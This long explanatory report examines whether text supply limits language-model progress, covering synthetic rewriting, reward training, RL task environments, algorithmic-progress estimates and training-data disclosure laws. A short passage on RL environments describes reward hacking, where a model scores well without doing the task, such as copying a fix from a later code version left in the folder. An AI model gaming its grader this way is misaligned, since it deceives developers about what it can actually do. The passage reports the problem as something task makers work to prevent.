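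Some theorists, quoted in *Position* (2025), claim that collapse generally persists even when human text is mixed in, unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Position* replies that when data accumulate, the error will probably stay bounded even if the human share shrinks towards zero, though in some cases only if the output of generated text doesn't grow too quickly. Much of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. The regression models trained on accumulating data don't collapse if the word means error that grows without limit, but an error 1.64 times as large as with real data counts as collapse if it means any lasting harm.

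Generated text eases a shortage of data only if adding it to the original text produces a better model than training on the original text alone. Avoiding model collapse is necessary for this but not sufficient.

### Rewriting the same pages many times

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested this in the setting of their 2025 experiments, with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of original and rewritten text. The comparison model was trained only on the originals, with its number of epochs and weight decay already tuned. They measured loss on ordinary web pages, so a model could not lower its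 loss just by imitating the rewriter's style.

The comparison model reached a loss of 3.55. With 32 rewrites per page the loss was 3.41, and adding more rewrites had nearly stopped lowering it.

Kim's team got better results from the same number of generated passages by combining them into long documents, which they call megadocs. In one version, all the rewrites of a page come before the original. In the other, the software cuts the page into 33 pieces, and at each of the 32 breaks the rewriting model inserts an explanation of how the text so far leads to the text that comes next. This second version lowered the loss to about 3.34.

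| Training text | Data efficiency | Gain in average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 1 | |
| With 32 separate rewrites per page | 1.48 | 5% |
| With the rewrites joined to the page | 1.64 | 6% |
| With 32 explanations inserted in the page | 1.80 | 9% |

Much of the megadocs' advantage came from longer training. At 32 passages per page, models could train on them for five times as many steps before overfitting. With the settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their lead no longer grew with the number of passages.

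Generated tokens improved the model far less than the same number of new tokens of web text would have. Based on the average length of a rewrite, 32 rewrites of every page total about 3.7 billion tokens. They improved the model as much as 96 million new tokens would have, a ratio of about 39 to one. The ratio for the inserted explanations was better, at about 14 to one. A developer with no other text to use might still find either method worthwhile, since generating the text requires only compute.

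Original text also remained important. In a smaller trial with two rewrites per page, leaving out the separate supply of original pages raised the loss from 3.456 to 3.521, cancelling about 70% of the gain. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues as earlier evidence that mixing in real text matters for predicting real text.

### What the rewriting model contributes

These results don't yet show that the 200 million tokens contained more than the comparison model learned from them. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 75,000 times as much text, so the rewriter could have added facts that the original pages lacked. The data processing inequality allows a gain from such an outside source. Kim's team would have preferred a rewriter trained on the same 200 million tokens, but a model trained on so little text can't reliably follow an instruction to rewrite a page.

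They argue that the teacher's knowledge is not the main cause, partly because larger students benefit more. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same material, each method lowered the loss by at least 0.06 more than it had for the smaller model. This is weak evidence, because a larger student might also absorb more of what the teacher knows.

Kim's team cites six studies in which increasing the rewriter's size stopped helping beyond a certain point. They include the study by Kang and colleagues and *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In another of the six, by Kotha and colleagues, replacing a rewriter of 8 billion parameters with one of 70 billion made no significant difference. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on knowledge, the larger model should have produced better training data,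 because it presumably contains far more knowledge.

Kotha's experiments also provide the clearest case of a model learning more from the same text. Training Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on a set of articles totalling 1.3 million tokens improved its accuracy on comprehension questions by up to 3.5%. Training it on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites of the articles improved its accuracy by 16.6%. Because the model wrote the rewrites itself, they could not supply outside knowledge that it lacked. They must have helped it make better use of the articles and of what it already knew.

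Rewriting worked only when the model doing it was good enough. Rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model helped little and sometimes did harm. This supports the suspicion that paraphrasing did poorly under the Compute-Data law because a fairly small model had written the paraphrases.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works without an outside teacher model. It finds related documents within the corpus and trains a model on the relationship between them, so that the model can write new documents for further training. A corpus may contain several accounts of the same subject, and ordinary training doesn't identify them as related. Kim and colleagues report that the method improved a model trained on the same original data. Because the method uses no outside source, such a gain comes from better use of the original text.

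A test with ensembles shows that rewriting differs in effect from the distillation in the 2025 experiments, where models learned from text that an earlier model had written freely. An unlimited ensemble of ordinary models would reach an estimated loss of 3.31, and one of distilled models would reach 3.32, so distillation didn't lower the limit. Rewriting lowered it by at least 0.12. But the test can't settle where that gain came from, since an ensemble trained on the original pages would also lack an outside teacher's knowledge.

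Whether the supply of data limits improvement matters most to the leading developers. A small laboratory can use a stronger model to extend its corpus, although the extra knowledge comes from text that another developer has already used. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so it needs methods that make better use of existing text. Kim and colleagues list Kimi K2 and Olmo 3 among the releases that used synthetic text, but the total token counts for those models do not show how much of the text was synthetic.

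### Selecting what a model writes

In the rewriting experiments, nobody checked whether the generated text was correct. A developer who uses a verifier to reject wrong answers can collect training examples that the original corpus did not contain, such as a working program for a task that had no written solution.

A verifier that relies on real-world tests or human judgment can also bring in new information, but its quality limits what the model can learn. According to Li and colleagues, the verifier's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias builds up.

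A weaker form of selection already happens on the web, because people who publish a chatbot's output may correct it or discard the worst attempts first. Gerstgrasser's experiments added everything the models wrote to the training data, so they may overstate the harm from generated text that people have chosen to publish.

### Training first on artificial data

Some researchers first train models on data that contain no language, hoping that the models will learn general skills, such as keeping track of distant dependencies, and then need less text to learn a language. One kind of data consists of brackets of many types, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Another comes from neural cellular automata, in which a random neural network supplies the rule that updates the cells. Such data contain no facts about the world, but a computer can produce them without limit. Lee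 and colleagues found in 2026 that training on 164 million tokens from cellular automata lowered the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of Lee's smaller experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. They found a similar gain of 5.4% from artificial data. Each token starts training with a list of random values, which the original setup drew with a standard deviation of 1. When they reduced this to 0.02, the model without artificial data improved by 9.0%, and adding artificial data no longer made a measurable difference. As with the diffusion models, much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. Stern's team did not search again for the best amount of artificial data after changing the starting values, so this experiment alone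 does not show that such data are useless.

In the paper's other experiments, adding the artificial data to the normal training helped a 336-million-parameter model that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting values. That is about as much language as a person may learn from. With a billion tokens, the artificial data no longer helped.

Artificial data never lowered the loss when they shared a fixed compute budget with text. Stern and colleagues gave models 100 million tokens of text and a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, and spent up to 10% of that budget on artificial data. Extra passes over the text were a better use of the compute in every case. At the largest scale, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better when the first 500 million were artificial. There were a few small gains on other tests at the lowest budgets, but on one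 group of tests, ordinary web text used in place of the artificial data gave a similar gain.

Where a benefit did appear, it came from better use of scarce text, since the artificial data contained no knowledge from a teacher model and no verifier had selected them. Forgetting may explain why the benefit did not last. In the runs that tracked it, performance on the artificial data began to deteriorate as soon as training on text started. Making artificial data 5% of every batch prevented this decline but did not significantly improve the prediction of text. None of these models had more than a billion parameters, and the mixed runs used untuned settings, so the best way to combine the two kinds of data is still unknown.

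## Learning from trial and reward instead of human text

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no examples of good work, so a shortage of text would not limit a skill that a program could learn from scores alone. Programs can learn board games this way. It is less clear whether scores alone are enough for language models, because training with rewards starts from a model that has already learned from text, and because somebody has to make the tasks.

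### A program that taught itself Go

AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned partly from the games of human experts and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself and, after three days of training, beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

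*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a method in which a neural network takes a board position and computes a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search looks ahead along the most likely lines of play and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The training software then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the winner of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

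Learning from trial and reward works in Go because the game has exact rules, so a computer can simulate every position perfectly. Games are also quick to play, since they require only computation, and the rules determine who won. Few useful tasks are like this. A program that designs drugs can't simulate a patient exactly, a clinical trial takes years, and doctors may disagree about whether a treatment worked.

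AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the maxim if "data" means records of what people have done. It isn't a counterexample to the information claim, because the rules of Go already determine the value of every position. The program gained the kind of structure that calculation creates and that epiplexity measures.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, began the current wave of this training. It works like this:

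1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming exercises with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training software makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
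5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

In a common version called GRPO, the software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It computes a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

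People supply problems and answers but no worked solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the model produced about 1.6 million attempts, or 34 per problem.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model can't start with random parameters, because it would write random tokens, almost never reach a correct answer, and so almost never earn a reward. Training it on text first makes it capable enough that some of its attempts succeed.

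### How much a reward can teach

A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This is at most 1 bit, and much less when success is rare or nearly certain.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |
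| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 15% |

The 1.6 million attempts in Cheng's run therefore yielded at most 1.6 million bits, or 0.2 megabytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text.

Rewards are a poor way to teach facts. A model that guesses at an unknown birthday gets about 0.03 bits of information from learning whether each guess is right, while a sentence that states the birthday provides all 8.5 bits. Rewards are much better suited to choosing between things the model can already do. In principle, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no rewards are enough to pick one strategy out of a million.

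Self-play also keeps the rewards informative. AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so it won about half its games and each result provided close to 1 bit of information. With a fixed problem, once the model solves it 99% of the time, another attempt provides as little information as it did when the model solved it 1% of the time.

### New abilities or better odds

Reward training clearly raises a language model's score on single attempts, but researchers disagree about what else it does. If it only makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, the model's abilities still come from its text corpus, which would continue to limit them.

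Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate on single attempts to 50% looks like it has added a new ability, although the model would probably have found the answer within 256 attempts before training.

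Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The reward-trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics and science problems, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the reward-trained version.

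Both results are possible because training can help with some problems and hurt with others. For example, a model might solve one problem on a test in 30% of attempts and the only other problem in 1%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

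Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school word problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the untrained model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

They conclude that the model before reward training sets a bound on what current reward training can achieve. However, the trained models were still far below that bound. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's score on a single attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the original model's score when it was allowed 256 attempts. Even if the bound is real, developers could improve single-attempt scores a great deal without new text.

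In the 2025 ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the original model did not have.

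Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in 2026. On most tests, especially in mathematics, training raised the single-attempt score but lowered the score within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training problems, since adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming test.

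But a model can score higher within 1,024 attempts without having learned anything new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises the rate to once in 500, the chance becomes 87%, even if the model uses the same solution as before. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses rare strategies is enough to raise or lower coverage.

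They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its attempts used a strategy that was absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 untrained attempts compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained ones used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer can lie. This isn't strong evidence that training produced new strategies, because binary search is standard in programming textbooks, and a strategy that a model uses 4% of the time has about an even chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

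### Combining known skills

Knowing exactly what a model could do beforehand makes it easier to test whether rewards create abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model to apply each one. They then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen in training, including combinations of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token of the same data produced none of these gains.

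Yuan and colleagues argue that the comparisons by Yue's team are misleading because they hold only on tasks that the untrained model already does well with enough attempts. Training can add little on such tasks.

The rewarded tasks have to involve combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used exercises with data structures, the lists and trees in which programs store information. One model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised sequences of operations. The first got better at single operations but gained little on sequences, while the second improved at both. On a task that required merging results from several branches, the first model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the problems got longer, although it carried out the individual operations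 nearly perfectly.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give the best evidence on the other side. They created an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 symbols and two kinds of problem. In one kind, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in the other, it had to find the starting number from the result. They taught one group of models to work forwards through the operations, a second to work backwards, and a third to do either. All three groups then practised on longer problems with rewards alone. The forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The models taught both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95%.

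No model invented the method it lacked. But these models had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for at most 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems. The training also penalized them for moving far from their starting behaviour, which discourages invention. The result shows how much can depend on earlier examples, but it provides little evidence about what models could discover with much longer training.

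This dispute is partly about words. Yuan and colleagues call a new combination a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues count chaining known steps as an improvement to an existing strategy. For the question of a ceiling, it matters more whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, and a higher success rate on each step can be enough for that. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 300-step task about once in 5 million attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. An Epoch AI essay similarly says that reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks that the earlier model could not do in any number of attempts.

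A model that never completes a 300-step task earns no rewards from it, so a developer has to start with shorter tasks. He et al. trained models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Training with rewards helped at the longer lengths, while models trained to copy worked solutions did well at the trained lengths but much worse beyond them. The models therefore learned more from the same tasks by practising them than by imitating solutions.

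### Curves with a fitted upper limit

Khatri and colleagues looked for a limit by fitting curves to long training runs, as other researchers had done for learning from text. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they describe the success rate R after an amount of compute C by

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the upper limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

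That method, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the fitted limit was success on 61% of attempts at problems held out from training, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points based on three independent runs. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time correctly predicted the success rate at 100,000 hours.

The limit depended on the training method. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the limit from 0.52 to 0.61. Greater precision adds no data, so the lower limit came from the method. The earlier loss of 3.75 was similar, since stronger weight decay improved on it. Letting the model write longer attempts or including more problems in each training step also raised the limit. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the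 reward-training compute.

In their main experiments, Khatri and colleagues repeatedly used the same collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The fitted limit therefore shows how far one method gets with that collection. They did not test how the limit depends on the number of problems, so we can't tell from it what a million more would add.

The S-shape is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to their runs, the S-curve and a straight line in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the success rate. Both fitted very well up to step 200. They continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any such line has to flatten eventually, but a good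 fit to the early part of a run doesn't show when that will happen.

### Experience and its supply

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect learning from trial and reward to overtake learning from text. In their 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that human text contains only what people already know and that the best of it is running out. A system that acts in the world keeps producing new data, and its rewards can come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate when the goal is fitness, instead of a person's opinion of its answer. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from Amii, Sutton's research institute in Canada, describes their argument as a move from human data alone to a system's own interactions and observations.

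One objection is that a system can learn from experience only if it has an environment to act in, tasks to attempt and a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded, so the supply of these becomes the limit.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter about how this supply is produced. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of source code with tools for editing it. A task consists of an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a copy of Airbnb for certain dates, and a grader, such as a program that checks the answer. A simulated spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

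Specialist start-ups, older data-labelling companies and the AI developers themselves all make environments. Demand began with mathematics and code, and is now growing quickly for office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. The interviews and an estimate in Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* give these costs:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
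| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Compute for one training run on one task | $480 |
| Compute for five runs on one task | $2,400 |

Mechanize builds environments, so it benefits if developers believe that cheap tasks waste compute. Its estimate assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. At a success rate of 50%, the attempts yield up to 64 bits of information, at $7.50 of compute per bit. At 1%, they yield about 5 bits, at over $90 per bit.

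In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, at least nine times as many as Khatri's or Cheng's team used. That would still be a small part of the company's costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

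Quality is harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, it might find the correct fix in a later version of the code left in the folder. Task makers have to test and repair a grader many times to prevent this, and they have to check that the experts they pay aren't getting a chatbot to write the tasks. Several interviewees said managing and checking this work was harder than finding the experts. One researcher said many copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

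Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, and ScaleRL drops problems at 90%. As models improve, more tasks become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

Models may be able to produce some of this supply themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes its own programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task is to find the output of a program, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that matches several examples. Running the program gives the correct result and filters out invalid tasks, such as programs that give a different result each time. Nobody has to write problems or answers, which brings language models closer to AlphaGo Zero's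 self-play. However, the model has already learned programming from text, so the "zero" in the title refers only to the reward training.

This approach works only where a computer can check the result. A computer can run a program to see whether it returns the right number, but it can't check in the same way whether the program is well designed or whether a reply will satisfy a customer. For those tasks, developers have to pay people to judge, use a second model as a judge and accept its biases, or wait for the outcome. A drug trial or a new sales strategy may take months to produce results, and more compute doesn't shorten the wait.

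## Why secret data and methods make a limit hard to measure

In the fixed-corpus experiments, the researchers knew exactly what text each model was trained on, so they could measure how much less text a better method needed. Only the developers of the strongest models know what those models were trained on. Outsiders mostly see test scores, which can rise because of more data or a better method. Only a better method eases a shortage of text, so it matters which one raised the score.

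### Two unknowns that appear as a product

To include the method in the scaling law, one multiplies the number of tokens by an efficiency, a:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(aD)^β

A method with a = 10 learns as much from one token as the baseline does from ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a by the number of training tokens, D, and calls the product effective data. It assumes that a grows exponentially over time.

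Suppose two companies train models of the same size. The first uses 14 trillion tokens and the baseline method, and the second uses 1.4 trillion tokens and a method ten times as efficient. With the corrected 2022 constants, both have a data penalty of 0.032 and therefore the same loss. But the first has used 14% of the world's roughly 100 trillion usable tokens, and the second 1.4%. If each company's corpus grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the first would run out of new text in 2.2 years and the second in 4.9.

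This is called an identification problem, because the observations fit more than one set of values for the unknowns. Watching for longer doesn't solve it. A company's scores could rise steadily for five years because only its corpus grew, in which case progress will slow when the text runs out, or because only its method improved, in which case a shortage of text would make little difference.

The equation is hard to apply to closed models because their developers usually keep the number of parameters secret too, and they publish test scores instead of loss. Reward training and better tools can raise those scores without improving text prediction.

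The efficiency may not be a single number, because a better method could raise the exponent β instead of multiplying D. In the earlier example, where β rises from 0.366 to 0.40, the method would have the same effect as 9 times as much text at 14 billion tokens and 14 times as much at 1.4 trillion. A small experiment would then underestimate how much the method would help a large developer.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

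Researchers usually measure improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. However, these estimates generally include gains from better data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the initial training on text.

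Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula makes a model's expected score rise along an S-curve as its capability, C, exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark. They then related capability to training compute, F:

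C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, the logarithm is natural, and b is the quality of the method. Between 2023 and 2025 the best models moved up the scale by much more than their extra compute would explain, and the rest of the gain is counted as a rise in b. At constant compute, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, each year's rise had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

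The range is so wide because k is hard to measure. Estimating it requires several models of different sizes trained in the same way, and Ho and colleagues had enough information on only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The first two Llama families gave estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gave 20. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the researcher took the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, and fitted a line to show how fast the record fell. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year,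 and an average that gives more weight to the levels the researcher trusted most gives a factor of about 60. These numbers include gains from post-training, which is everything done after the initial training on text, such as reward training. They also measure progress in catching up with an existing model, which is easier than building the best one, partly because developers can train on the existing model's output.

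Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources that all give about 3 or 4 times a year. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one source measures the compute used in training, another starts from falling prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei.

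To judge whether text will run short, we need to know how much text these methods save. If the savings were split evenly between parameters and tokens, a method that cut compute by a factor of 9 would cut the text needed by a factor of 3. The last column of the table uses this assumption.

| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Years to a tenfold saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times | 4.7 |
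| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 |

However, a method can save compute without saving any text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from the discovery by Hoffmann's team that models should be smaller and train on more text. This saved compute by using more text, which made the shortage worse.

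The gains also depended on scale. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the paper's modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If this pattern is real, some apparent progress in methods came from running a few old inventions on bigger computers.

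Epoch AI's author also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. The newsletter compares GPT-2, released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs aren't very different. Over the same period, developers moved from training on barely edited web pages to training on heavily filtered and partly synthetic text. The author isn't fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

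If the argument is right, it supports one reading of the maxim, that the quality of data matters more than the algorithm. It doesn't support the claim that the supply of data limits how far models can improve, because filtering makes each remaining token more useful, and a developer can therefore improve its model with fewer tokens.

### What developers disclose

Publishing D would remove one of the unknowns. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41, down 17 from the year before. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since the team raised the standard for several points and added new ones.

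IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Most companies did poorly on training data, as they had in both earlier editions. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model, a category that includes its size. Outsiders who want to apply the scaling law to these companies' models therefore usually lack both the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D).

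Companies can publish a model's parameters without publishing its training data. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but scored only 26 and 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for calling a system open source. A company with a low score can still disclose something useful. Alibaba announced that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which is the most important number for judging whether text is running short.

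The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard for these summaries. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and a corpus containing all the world's usable text would both fall in the top band.

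Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have been checking whether companies comply. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, they describe the summaries as very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and the team found some others only by accident. The lab lists a summary as missing if its researchers couldn't find it, and the list includes those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. An earlier count by Maynard, on a personal blog, found summaries on the official template for eleven models from seven developers, but none from Anthropic or Mistral. The Dublin team later found pages for both companies, so either the companies had published them in the meantime or the pages were easy to miss.

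California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to describe their training data. According to LawAI, they may give its size as a range or an estimate. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted their descriptions by January 1, and that the law sets no specific penalty for companies that don't comply. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as general, without details of particular datasets.

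Neither law was written to help anyone measure data efficiency. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains that the European summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A copyright owner needs to know whether a company used a particular website, but estimating *a* requires knowing the number of distinct tokens, how often the model was trained on them and how much of the text was synthetic.

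### Why developers keep quiet

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. A good method for filtering and mixing data takes years of experiments to develop, and a rival could copy it in weeks. xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, as unconstitutional shortly before it took effect.

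Copyright gives companies another reason for secrecy. A list of sources could become evidence in court, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Security is a third reason, because someone who knows which websites a developer uses can plant harmful text on them, and published methods help everyone who wants to build a similar system. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the worry that if new methods are easy to copy, people with little expertise could soon train models that could help them make biological weapons.

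Critics have a good reply on copyright, since owners of books and articles can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers behind the transparency index see an urgent need for policies to address secrecy about training data. IBM's score also shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the most capable chatbot.

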